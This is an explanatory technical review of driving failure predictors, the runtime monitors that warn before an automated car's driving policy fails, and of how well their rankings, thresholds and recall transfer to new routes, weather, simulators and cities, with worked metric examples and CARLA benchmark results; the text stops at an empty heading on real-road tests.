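# Transfer of driving failure predictors across routes, cities, weather, simulators and physical cars

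## What is a driving failure predictor, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

A driving failure predictor is a program that runs alongside an automated driving system and raises an alarm when that system is likely to leave the road, collide or break a traffic rule within the next few seconds. The alarm gives a human driver time to take the wheel, or the car time to stop by itself. Papers also call such programs runtime monitors, safety monitors or misbehaviour predictors.

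The predictor monitors the driving policy, which is the trained network or networks that turn sensor input into steering, speed or a planned path. Some policies are a single network that maps camera images directly to steering angles. Others, such as Baidu's Apollo, chain separate modules for perception, prediction of other road users, planning and control. Neural networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*), so engineers cannot rely on the policy's own confidence alone and need a second program to predict failures.

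Engineers build a predictor in a source setting, meaning a particular car or simulator on particular roads in particular conditions. They may then want to use it in a target setting where some of these differ. The predictor transfers to the extent that it still works there. "Works" can mean several things, and in practice a predictor can satisfy some of these meanings without satisfying the others.

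### From camera frame to alarm

SelfOracle, a tool that Stocco and Calzana (2019) presented in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, shows the whole chain in a simple form. The car drives in the Udacity simulator, which runs on a game engine and delivers ten to twelve camera frames a second. The driving policy, for instance NVIDIA's DAVE-2 network, maps each frame to a steering angle and the car turns. The same frame also goes to an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. Stocco and Calzana trained the autoencoder only on frames from ordinary sunny driving, so it rebuilds those well and rebuilds a frame of heavy rain at night badly. The score is the reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between the pixels of the frame x and of its rebuilt copy x′:

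e = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x − x′)²

where W and H are the width and height of the image and C is the number of colour channels.

The predictor raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, to the errors from ordinary driving. They then chose a false-alarm rate ε and set the threshold θ so that a share ε of the fitted curve lies above it. This gives θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F is the fitted cumulative distribution. On the DAVE-2 data the fitted curve had shape 15 and rate 392, which gives a mean error of about 0.038. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent puts the threshold near 0.065.

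At that frame rate, one frame in a hundred is about one every nine seconds, and a single odd frame seldom affects the driving. SelfOracle therefore averages the last few errors before comparing them with the threshold. Suppose it starts to rain. The averaged error climbs from 0.04 past 0.065, SelfOracle raises the alarm, and some seconds later DAVE-2 steers the car out of its lane. Stocco and Calzana counted an alarm only if it came more than four seconds before the failure, to leave time for a countermeasure.

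### Where the score comes from

Reconstruction error uses only the camera image. Other scores use the driving policy itself, for example through an attention map, which marks the pixels that most influence the policy's output. In *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), attention during ordinary driving is concentrated along the edges of the lane, but a few seconds before a failure much of it has shifted to the background. ThirdEye turns each map into one number by averaging its values, by measuring the change since the previous map, or by passing it through an autoencoder.

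Predictive uncertainty is how much a network's answers to the same input differ. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) measured it in two ways in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They ran one policy many times on the same frame, switching off random neurons each time, and they ran several copies of the policy trained from different random starting points. In both cases, the score is the spread of the steering angles.

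If the policy outputs a planned path, the predictor can compute its score from that path. The simplest method checks whether the planned path overlaps the path that the policy predicts for another vehicle. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this method as a baseline in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) instead estimate how much errors in such predictions would affect the cost of the plan. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* applies machine learning to the sequence of planned paths.

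The last main source is a small classifier on the policy's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attached a linear classifier with at most 2,300 parameters to three large policies without changing them. In a modular system, the nearest equivalent to these activations is the messages between modules. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) fed these messages to a network that outputs the risk of a collision.

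### Novelty-based and error-trained predictors

SelfOracle is a novelty-based predictor, trained only on ordinary driving, that scores how unfamiliar the current input is. An error-trained predictor learns from the driving policy's recorded failures or errors. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) built an early example in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*. They compared the policy's steering and speed with what a human driver had done on the same Swiss roads, and labelled a moment hazardous if the two differed by more than a set amount at any point in the next two seconds. They then trained a network to predict the label from video and the car's recent speed and steering.

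Both families of predictor can draw their scores from the same kind of source. ThirdEye uses attention maps for a novelty-based predictor, while *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) feeds similar maps to a network trained on the policy's steering errors. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, fitted both kinds of predictor to the same internal features of a network that draws lane maps. Predictive uncertainty fits neither family neatly, since it measures disagreement rather than unfamiliarity, but it shares the main practical advantage of novelty-based predictors in that nobody has to collect failures first.

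But a novelty-based predictor may raise an alarm in a light mist that was absent from the policy's training data, even if the policy drives well through it. It may also miss a failure when a poorly trained policy leaves the lane on a sunny road it was trained on, because nothing in the image looks unusual. Ferreira and colleagues make the general point that unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous and familiar ones not always safe. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) build on this point in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, with camera-guided aircraft landing as their test case. Their classification separates conditions outside those the designers intended, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs on which the model will actually err.

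Error-trained predictors target the last of these directly. But they can learn only from recorded failures, and a new setting may produce different ones.

### Counting alarms

Definitions of failure vary a good deal between studies. Cheng and colleagues label a moment as positive if a collision follows within H seconds. Liang and colleagues use a two-second horizon and also count red-light and stop-sign violations and departures from the route. In both studies the policy drove a simulated car, so its mistakes affected what happened next. Hecker and colleagues used recordings of human driving, so the policy never moved the car, and they counted disagreement with the human driver as failure. Advani and colleagues did the same for a planning network, and one of their labels marks plans that stray more than two metres on average from the recorded path. Because the labels differ so much, predictors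 with equal scores in different studies may not be equally good at predicting crashes.

The counts in the following table are invented. They are for a long drive split into 1,000 short windows, 50 of which come just before a failure (one window per failure).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window before a failure | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe window | 38 | 912 | 950 |

Recall is the share of failures that the predictor warns of in time, here 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe windows in which it raises an alarm, here 38 out of 950, or 4 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are followed by a failure, here 40 out of 78, or 51 per cent.

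Precision depends on both the predictor and how often the policy fails. If there had been only 5 failures alongside the same 950 safe windows, and the predictor had caught 4 of them, recall and false-alarm rate would be unchanged, but only 4 of the 42 alarms would be correct, a precision of under 10 per cent. Comparing precision between two settings with different failure rates is therefore a poor way to judge transfer.

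All three numbers are measured at one threshold. Lowering it raises both recall and false alarms, so neither means much alone. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, which uses 14 hours of automated driving data from BMW, reports an accuracy above 85 per cent seven seconds ahead. That is a long warning, but the reported false-alarm rate is 20 per cent, so the predictor would raise an alarm in one of every five safe moments.

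AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen pre-failure window scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The table has 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and if the pre-failure window scored higher in 42,750 of them, the AUROC would be 0.9. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

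Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the failure. Averaging it over successful warnings alone makes a predictor that misses many failures look better than it is, so Liang and colleagues count a missed failure as a lead time of zero. If the 40 warnings in the table came an average of 2.5 seconds before failure, including the missed failures would lower the average to 2.0 seconds. The lead time needed depends on speed. Grewal and colleagues treat three seconds as sufficient at 30 miles an hour in the Udacity simulator.

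Recall also depends on whether it is calculated over frames or failures. Liang and colleagues count a failure as caught if at least one alarm comes in the two seconds before it. For one policy, the same alarms gave a recall of 0.30 by frames and 0.50 by failures.

### What changes, and what may carry over

A shift is any difference between the data in the source and target settings. The mildest kind that researchers test is a new road in the same simulator, with different bends and junctions but the same rendering and car. A new city also brings different buildings, markings and traffic. Weather and light can change on the same road. Ferreira and colleagues class rain, fog and darkness as a covariate shift, which changes how the image looks but not its content. They distinguish this from a semantic shift, such as pedestrians in winter clothes or an overturned truck.

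A new simulator changes the rendering and often the vehicle physics. CARLA, a common research simulator, draws its scenes from artificial 3D models, whereas NeuroNCAP, which Xiong and colleagues used, generates camera views with a neural network fitted to real recordings. A physical car adds real sensors, tyres and delays. These changes often occur together, and an experiment that makes several at once cannot show which one worsened the predictor's performance.

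A predictor's ranking can transfer to a new setting even when its alarm threshold does not. In ranking transfer, moments before a failure still tend to score higher than safe moments in the target setting. In threshold transfer, the threshold from the source setting still gives about the same false-alarm rate and recall. Suppose that in the source city, safe frames score between 0.03 and 0.05, frames before a failure score between 0.07 and 0.09, and the threshold is 0.065. If every score rises by 0.04 in a new city with busier backgrounds, the order of the frames doesn't change and the AUROC is still 1, but every safe frame now sets off the alarm.

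Recall can also drop sharply while the false-alarm rate stays the same, if the policy starts to fail for reasons that don't affect the score. Few alarms in a new setting are therefore not evidence that the predictor works. Lead time can shrink independently. A score that used to rise four seconds before a failure may rise only one second before it, which is too late to help, even though the ranking of frames still looks reasonable.

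### What counts as a test of transfer

A test shows transfer only if nobody trained or tuned the predictor on the target setting. Liang and colleagues tested their predictor on new routes in two ways, keeping the policy, the classifier and the statistics for scaling its inputs fixed in both. In the first, they chose a new threshold for each target so that at most 5 per cent of its negative frames, those with no failure close ahead, raised an alarm. This requires labels for the target frames, which a car on a new road does not have, so the result shows only how well the predictor ranks frames. In the second, they kept the threshold from the source routes, and only this version tests whether the threshold transfers.

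Tuning can also happen less visibly. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a random split of frames puts near-copies of the test data into the training data. Liang and colleagues avoid this by keeping each route within one split, and Advani and colleagues by keeping all frames of a scene together. Hecker and colleagues went further and used separate datasets for the policy, the predictor and the test, because a policy makes too few errors on its own training data for a predictor to learn from. Grewal and colleagues set their thresholds from sunny driving, as a fair test requires, but then reported each predictor at whichever of five confidence levels had worked best on the test failures, so their figures are somewhat better than a user who had to choose the level in advance could expect.

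Where each rate was measured also matters. SelfOracle's headline result combines a recall of 77 per cent in the target setting (injected rain, snow, fog and darkness) with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in the source setting (nominal conditions). Judging whether the threshold transfers requires the false-alarm rate during safe moments in the target setting.

Retraining a predictor in the target setting shows how much new data it needs to work well there, which is a separate question from whether it transfers. In EvoEye, for example, Cheng and colleagues repeatedly find simulated drives on which the current predictor errs, add them to its training data and update it, until the simulation budget runs out. Even a light adjustment belongs in the same category. An engineer can refit SelfOracle's gamma curve to an hour of ordinary driving in a new city without any failures or labels, but this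 produces a new threshold, and its success doesn't show whether the old one would work there.

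## Why might a predictor stop working in a new setting?

A predictor can stop working in a new setting for at least four reasons. All its scores may shift up or down while the danger stays the same. The cue that marked danger may disappear or reverse. The driving policy may start to fail in ways not found in the recorded failures. Failures may also become rarer or more common, which changes the precision of the alarms even if the predictor works as before.

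An engineer with labelled data from the target setting could tell these causes apart, because each produces a different pattern in the measurements. The table shows the pattern each one produces alone, but a move to a new city or a new car usually brings several at once.

| What changes | Driving example | AUROC | False-alarm rate at the old threshold | Recall at the old threshold | Would a new threshold help? |
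|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores drift | A new track has denser foliage | Same | Rises or falls | Rises or falls with it | Yes |
| The cue disappears or reverses | Roadworks have no warning sign | Falls to 0.5 or below | Could go either way | Falls | No |
| The policy fails in new ways | A lorry blocks the whole road | Falls | Same | Falls | Only at the cost of more false alarms |
| Failures become rarer or more common | Engineers install a better policy | Same | Same | Same | Not needed, though precision changes |

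### When all scores drift

SelfOracle's threshold rule shows how sensitive a fixed threshold is to drift. The gamma curve that Stocco and Calzana fitted to ordinary driving had shape 15 and rate 392. Because the shape is a whole number, a short formula gives the share of errors above a threshold θ:

P(error > θ) = e^(−z) · Σ z^k / k!, summed over k = 0, 1, …, 14, where z = 392 · θ

The result is 0.01 when z = 25.45, so the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is 25.45 / 392 = 0.0649.

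Suppose the car moves to a track with denser foliage. The autoencoder reconstructs leaves poorly, so every error rises by 25 per cent, but the policy drives as well as before. An error on the new track now exceeds the alarm threshold of 0.0649 if the matching error on the old track exceeded 0.0649 / 1.25 = 0.0519. Putting 0.0519 into the formula gives z = 20.36 and a false-alarm rate of 9.2 per cent. The other rows below are calculated the same way.

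| Change in every error | Matching threshold on the old track | z | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0649 | 25.45 | 1.0% |
| Up 25% | 0.0519 | 20.36 | 9.2% |
| Up 50% | 0.0433 | 16.96 | 28.4% |
| Down 20% | 0.0811 | 31.81 | 0.03% |

The false-alarm rate climbs so fast because the threshold sits in the thin tail of the distribution of errors. The errors have a mean of 0.038 and a standard deviation of about 0.010, so a 25 per cent rise in error moves the distribution up by roughly one standard deviation. At eleven frames a second, the car would go from one false alarm every nine seconds to about one every second.

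This calculation treats each frame separately, whereas SelfOracle averages the last few errors. Averaging narrows the spread of scores, so alarms start later as the errors drift upwards, but then increase more suddenly. Fewer scores cross the threshold after a small drift, but averaging doesn't lower the mean. Once errors have risen by more than about 70 per cent, the mean is above the threshold and the alarm is on most of the time.

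Downward drift is easier to overlook. If every error falls by 20 per cent, a frame before a failure that would have scored 0.075 scores 0.060, falls below the threshold and raises no alarm. False alarms also almost vanish, so an engineer who counted only alarms might think the predictor had improved.

If the drift is the same everywhere in the target setting, the ranking doesn't change and a new threshold solves the problem. Uneven drift is harder to fix. In the earlier example, the scores of two cities differ by 0.04 throughout, and the AUROC is 1 within each. Pooling equal numbers of frames from both lowers the AUROC to about 0.875, because the safe frames of the second city score the same 0.07 to 0.09 as the pre-failure frames of the first. No single threshold separates safe frames from pre-failure frames in both cities. The same problem can occur within a single drive that passes from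 open road into forest.

### When the cue disappears or reverses

A trained network learns whatever cues accompanied the right answer in its training data, and some of these may be coincidences of the source setting. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested driving policies on 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a deliberate change. Policies were scored out of 100 on a combination of driving quality and success rate. Removing the main warning sign from a construction site lowered the score of TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a laser scanner, from 33 to 0. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were removed and only the large warning sign remained, even though the simulator gives PlanT the exact position of every object. These policies had learned to change lanes in response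 to the usual signs or cones, and the obstacle alone did not make them do so.

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested policies, not failure predictors, but a predictor trained on errors learns from the same kind of data and could pick up the same shortcuts. If most recorded collisions happened near cones, the predictor's score might stay low at a construction site without cones and rise at a harmless site with cones in the next lane.

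The cue can also be a type of manoeuvre. Advani and colleagues trained a predictor for VAD, a network that plans the car's path, on 24 numbers describing the navigation command, the car's own motion and the planned path. The predictor had no direct view of the scene, but it ranked large planning errors with an AUROC of 0.924. Some of this performance may come from turns being harder to plan than straight stretches. That part of the signal would disappear on a motorway without turns.

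Novelty-based predictors have a similar weakness, because reconstruction error depends on how detailed an image is as well as how unfamiliar it is. In an extreme case from *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (2021), an autoencoder trained only on images of the more complex of two kinds of particle jet rebuilt the simpler, unfamiliar kind better than the kind it was trained on. In *Fixing Bias in Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detection with Lipschitz Discriminators* (2019), models trained on handwritten zeros gave an all-black image a lower anomaly score than many genuine zeros. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) describes the worst case, in which an autoencoder perfectly rebuilds an input far from all its training data and so scores it no higher than the most ordinary training example.

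None of these three works tested driving, but an unlit road at night is close to an all-black image. An autoencoder trained in daylight could therefore give its lowest errors at night, when a policy trained in daylight is most likely to leave the lane. The AUROC would then fall below 0.5, and changing the threshold would not raise it. Reversing the score would work, but an engineer would need recorded failures from night driving to know to do so.

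### When the policy fails in new ways

*Fail2Drive* also contains situations that expose failures ordinary CARLA routes would not reveal. In one, a wall blocks the road, and most versions of the wall carry a full-size photograph of a road. All four policies that Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed closely fell from around 100 points to 0. SimLingo, which drives with a single front camera, planned a path along the road in the photograph. In another situation, a small group of pedestrians walks along the car's lane. SimLingo collided with them in 87 per cent of cases, often after describing a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

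An error-trained predictor built on ordinary routes would have learned from other failures, such as badly judged merges. In the target setting, its score may still rise before a bad merge but stay low in front of the wall. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of familiar kinds of failure and 10 per cent of new kinds. If the target setting has equal numbers of each, recall drops from 80 to 45 per cent. The false-alarm rate need not change, so the alarm record would not show that half the failures were of a kind the predictor mostly misses.

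Some evidence suggests that different failures involve different internal features of a policy. Liang and colleagues built a predictor that separately scores the policy's features for other road users, the car itself and the map. Before collisions, the scores for road users and the car rose, while the map score changed less. The map score rose markedly on routes where the policy broke traffic rules or strayed off course. If nearly all the failures in the source setting were collisions, a predictor trained there would give the map features little weight and might miss red-light violations in a city with many more traffic lights.

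New failures can also appear on familiar roads, for example after engineers retrain the policy. Stocco and colleagues point out that a predictor that uses only camera images cannot detect such failures, because the images look the same before and after the update.

### When failures become rarer or more common

Let p be the share of windows that come just before a failure, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Then:

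precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose a predictor has a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If 10 per cent of 10,000 driving windows precede a failure, it gives 800 correct alarms and 450 false ones, a precision of 0.64. If only 1 per cent do, it gives 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so precision falls to 0.14 and about six out of seven alarms the driver receives are false.

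Published figures show the same effect. Stocco and Calzana ran SelfOracle with two steering networks, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur. In one version of the test, SelfOracle had higher recall with Chauffeur than with DAVE-2 (81 per cent against 76) and a lower false-alarm rate (9.6 per cent against 13.4). Yet its precision was lower with Chauffeur (20 per cent against 33) because Chauffeur failed less often. Of Chauffeur's 4,213 windows, 121 preceded a failure, compared with 196 of 2,470 for DAVE-2. If Chauffeur had failed as often as DAVE-2, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of about 42 per cent.

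A harder setting can raise precision and hide a real decline in the predictor. Suppose that in fog, the share of windows that precede a failure rises from 10 to 30 per cent, while recall drops from 0.8 to 0.6 and the false-alarm rate doubles to 0.10. Precision still rises from 0.64 to 0.72, because failures are more common.

Any measure built on precision has this problem, including PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Liang and colleagues tested one predictor on the same drives but varied how long before a failure a frame counts as positive. Lengthening this window from one second to three made more frames positive, which raised the PR-AUC from 0.176 to 0.315, while AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.803.

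Precision depends partly on how common collisions are in a dataset, so it can't be compared directly between datasets. On nuScenes, a set of real recordings, the predictor that Xiong and colleagues built caught half of all collisions with a precision of 46.5 to 63.1 per cent, depending on the planner. In the NeuroNCAP simulator, with the planner UniAD, it caught half with a precision of 95.0 per cent. But 50.4 per cent of the NeuroNCAP samples were collisions, so the false-alarm rate there was about 2.7 per cent. If only 2 per cent of samples were collisions, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 28 per cent. The higher precision in the simulator is therefore no evidence that the predictor works better there.

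### Are unfamiliar scenes dangerous?

The argument for using novelty-based predictors in new settings is that they measure how much the input differs from the training data, so fog or a new city should raise their scores. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019), an autoencoder trained on simulator images of a sunny motorway separated foggy images from sunny ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. It did equally well at separating city streets from the motorway.

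But if the policy can drive in the city, this predictor would raise false alarms there almost continuously. The experiment did not include a driving policy, so it can't show whether the fog made driving worse.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that finding inputs that differ from the training data is a different task from finding inputs on which a particular model is wrong. Replacing one network with another changes which images cause errors, but not which images are unfamiliar.

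One study simulated a perfect novelty detector for image classifiers, one that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one, using 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. When the unfamiliar images showed objects the classifier had no label for, every alarm was correct because the classifier could not be right. However, in most of these cases the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were merely brighter, blurred or pixelated, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

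In one of their examples, a classifier was right on 93.7 per cent of ordinary images, 80.4 per cent of moderately brightened images and 37.9 per cent of strongly brightened ones. Suppose half the images are ordinary and half are moderately brightened, and a perfect novelty detector flags exactly the brightened ones. It catches 76 per cent of the classifier's errors, but only 20 per cent of the flagged images are misclassified. With strong brightening, it catches 91 per cent of the errors, and 62 per cent of the flagged images are misclassified. Novelty is thus a fairly good guide to errors when the shift is severe but a poor one when it is mild.

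Some changes also harm driving policies much more than others, even though all the changes in *Fail2Drive* are new to the policies. Among the four policies that Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed closely, the average score fell by 54 per cent when the change called for new behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road. It fell by 34 per cent when the car had to steer around something unfamiliar and by 7 per cent when it only had to slow down or stop. Changes that required no reaction, such as cones in another lane, did the least harm. Odd textures on stop signs made no difference to three of the four policies.

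In one scenario from the same benchmark, an emergency vehicle takes the self-driving car's right of way. Two policies collided noticeably more often when the researchers replaced the emergency vehicle with a regular car. Regular cars are familiar, so a novelty-based predictor would probably not give the changed scene a higher score.

Whether fog harms a model's performance depends on both the fog and the model. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) notes that images with light fog barely differ from the training images and may not affect performance. It tested two image-labelling networks, and one was more robust to fog than the other. The same foggy image can therefore be equally unfamiliar to two networks but cause problems for only one.

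Measuring predictive uncertainty does not solve this problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that high uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different things. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has a feature that separates the two.

Despite these objections, novelty-based predictors have some use. Policies tend to drive worse in unfamiliar conditions, so a high average novelty score over a whole drive is a reasonable sign of trouble. Predicting failures is harder, because the predictor has to pick out the few dangerous seconds in a foggy drive where every frame is unfamiliar.

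### Can a predictor trained on errors do better?

Error-trained predictors learn to recognise danger directly, which helps at least in the source setting. Advani and colleagues compared an error-trained predictor with a novelty score on a network that draws lane maps, using test data similar to the training data. With features from the network's bird's-eye view of the road, the error-trained predictor detected frames with large lane errors with an AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.729 for the novelty score. With features from the camera images, the AUROCs were 0.753 and 0.679.

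The main reason an error-trained predictor might fail in a new setting is that it is also a neural network. Its inputs there lie outside its training data, just as the policy's do, so its output may be wrong for the same reason. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* calls this a catch-22 and asks whether supervising one deep network with another gains anything. It answers that safety engineers routinely use two independently built components for the same job. This redundancy protects the car only if the two components tend to fail at different times, and a predictor that reads the policy's internal signals may fail on the same inputs as the policy.

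The predictor arguably has an easier task than the policy, because it only has to detect signs of trouble rather than find the right steering angle. Some of these signs, such as a rapidly closing gap to the car ahead, may look much the same in any city. Only tests in new settings can show whether trained predictors rely on such general signs or on local shortcuts.

*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) combines the two approaches by training a second model to predict the errors of the first. The second model's inputs include an estimate of how common similar examples were in the training data and a measure of how much the first model's answers vary. It can then learn how much error usually accompanies a given degree of unfamiliarity. In the paper's simplest demonstration, the first model fits a curve to points at both ends of an interval and greatly underestimates its own error in the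 gap between them. The second model corrects this using the errors on a few extra points. For a driving system, the equivalent would be a few recorded errors from the new setting, which an engineer may not have.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents a method that needs no recorded failures. It predicts failure when a run of unfamiliar observations coincides with high uncertainty about the robot's next action. In the robot tasks tested, this distinguished unfamiliar situations that led to failure from those that did not. The method would not flag an unfamiliar scene in which the policy still has one clear action. It would therefore have trouble detecting SimLingo's confident path into the picture of a road as a failure, if the policy's uncertainty stayed low there.

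### What results would support each side?

If the argument for novelty-based predictors is right, recall should stay about the same or rise in a new setting. The critics' argument implies that false alarms will rise too, including in conditions the policy handles well, and that AUROC will depend heavily on where the safe frames come from. AUROC should be high when a test compares failures in the rain with safe driving in the sun, and much lower when both come from the same rainy drive.

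If danger looks similar everywhere, the AUROC of error-trained predictors should stay close to its value in the source setting and above that of novelty-based predictors. If danger varies between settings, the AUROC of error-trained predictors should fall as the target setting becomes less like the source, perhaps until novelty-based predictors do better. Recall should then fall most for kinds of failure missing from the training data. False alarms might not increase, so the decline would be hard to notice on the road.

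The most informative experiment would run both kinds of predictor with the same policy on the same drives in the target setting, and measure their recall and false alarms. It would include at least one change that looks striking but doesn't make the policy drive worse, such as a mild mist, because the two kinds of predictor should differ most in that case.

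## Does a predictor keep working on new routes and in new cities?

In simulation, the most thoroughly tested predictor ranked dangerous moments on new routes about as well as on its original test routes, and its old threshold gave tolerable false-alarm rates. On real roads, most of the evidence comes from programs that monitor object detectors rather than whole driving policies. Their results after transfer range from good to little better than guessing. A search found no driving failure predictor that had been built in one city and tested in another.

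Many experiments can't show whether a predictor keeps working on new routes or in new cities, because its training data included the test roads. For example, SelfOracle's training data covered all three tracks on which Stocco and Calzana tested it.

### New routes in the CARLA simulator

In October 2026, Liang and colleagues tested their Structured Representation Probe on routes that were not in its training data. The probe is a small linear classifier that takes a driving policy's internal activations as input. They tested it on three policies, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD. Each policy represents a scene as a set of vectors (lists of numbers). Actor vectors represent other road users, ego vectors represent the car's own motion and plan, and map vectors represent lanes, junctions and stop lines.

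The probe rescales each vector using statistics from the training routes, then converts it into a single risk value, ℓ = w · x + b. Here x is the rescaled vector, and the weights w and constant b differ between actor, ego and map vectors. The probe then combines all N risk values into one score r between 0 and 1:

g = log( (1/N) · Σ e^ℓ ), r = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

The exponential lets one high-risk vector outweigh many low-risk ones. Suppose a scene has ten vectors, nine with a risk value of −4 and one, for a pedestrian stepping into the road, with a value of 2. A plain average would be −3.4, giving a score of 0.03, while the formula above gives 0.43.

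Dividing by N stops a crowded scene from scoring higher just because it has more vectors, but it also lets harmless vectors dilute a dangerous one. If a busier street added ten more vectors at −4, the same pedestrian would produce a score of only 0.28. A threshold chosen on quiet roads could then be too high for a city centre.

The routes came from Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark covering several towns and kinds of weather. Liang and colleagues trained the probe on 132 routes, used 44 to select the final version and its threshold, and tested it on another 44. During training, the probe also had to predict the type of failure: a collision with a moving road user, a collision with a fixed object, or a rule violation. Only the general score r triggers alarms, but the extra task raised the AUROC for DriveTransformer from 0.793 to 0.833.

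They then ran the same policies and probes, unchanged, on 220 new Bench2Drive routes and on the 20 validation routes of CARLA Leaderboard 2.0, another benchmark in the same simulator. The table gives the AUROC for each set.

| Policy | Original test routes (44) | New Bench2Drive routes (220) | Leaderboard 2.0 routes (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.864 | 0.829 |
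| VAD | 0.853 | 0.923 | 0.878 |

The largest fall in AUROC is 0.064, for DriveTransformer on the Leaderboard routes, while VAD's AUROC rose on both new sets. AUROC depends partly on how easy the safe moments are to tell from the dangerous ones, which varies between sets of routes. The rise therefore doesn't show that the probe improved, and the falls may partly reflect harder routes. The study doesn't include a second probe trained on the new routes, which would show how high the AUROC could go there.

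It also has no results for simpler predictors on the new routes. On the original routes, the strongest alternative by AUROC measured how much the policy's recent plans and controls changed from one moment to the next. It scored 0.715, 0.751 and 0.810 for the three policies, below the probe each time. This predictor might transfer as well as the probe does, since a plan that keeps changing could be a bad sign on any road.

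On the new Bench2Drive routes, the probe for DriveTransformer relied mainly on the ego vectors, which represent the policy's own motion and plan. When Liang and colleagues deleted these vectors, the AUROC fell from 0.807 to 0.716. Deleting the actor vectors lowered it to 0.785, and deleting the map vectors barely changed it (0.804). The reliance on ego vectors may help explain why the probe transferred well, because a car's own movements probably differ less between routes than its surroundings do.

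### Keeping the old threshold

Liang and colleagues also tested the alarms at the threshold from the original validation routes. The table compares these results with those from a threshold reselected on each target to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5 per cent. Recall is calculated per failure rather than per frame.

| Target routes | Policy | False-alarm rate, old threshold | Recall, old threshold | Recall, reselected threshold |
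|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Bench2Drive | DriveTransformer | 6.36% | 0.723 | 0.681 |
| New Bench2Drive | UniAD | 5.53% | 0.719 | 0.705 |
| New Bench2Drive | VAD | 2.66% | 0.690 | 0.793 |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | DriveTransformer | 2.88% | 0.684 | 0.737 |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | UniAD | 5.56% | 0.500 | 0.444 |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | VAD | 2.78% | 0.647 | 0.765 |

Reselecting the threshold keeps the false-alarm rate near 5 per cent even if the scores drift, so it hides the drift. With DriveTransformer, the same threshold gave more than twice as many false alarms on the new Bench2Drive routes as on the Leaderboard routes. With VAD, the old threshold was stricter than necessary on both targets. Reselecting it with labels from the new Bench2Drive routes could have caught 79 per cent of failures there instead of 69 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

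This drift is mild, with false-alarm rates between 2.66 and 6.36 per cent. None of the six combinations produced the very high rate that a fixed threshold can cause.

The weakest result is UniAD's recall of 0.500 on the Leaderboard routes, compared with 0.719 on the new Bench2Drive routes. Half the failures on the Leaderboard routes came without a warning, even though the AUROC was 0.829. The average lead time also dropped, from 1.18 to 0.73 seconds, mainly because missed failures count as zero. For the failures the probe caught, the average was about 1.5 seconds, compared with 1.6 on the new Bench2Drive routes.

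These Leaderboard figures rest on very few failures, because each route can contribute at most one. UniAD's recall values of 0.444 and 0.500 match 8 and 9 failures out of 18, so the two thresholds differ by only one detected failure. A 95 per cent confidence interval for 9 out of 18 runs from about 29 to 71 per cent. The drop from 72 per cent is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The recall values for the other policies match totals of 19 failures for DriveTransformer and 17 for VAD. All three policies therefore failed on nearly every Leaderboard route, but the probe's ranking was still useful.

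All of these results come from one simulator and the same three policies. The original routes already covered several towns and kinds of weather, so a new route in this test was not necessarily in a new town. The cameras, the rendering and the behaviour of simulated traffic also stayed the same. A real move to another city could change how the streets look and how traffic behaves, and perhaps the cameras too.

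### Early tests on real roads

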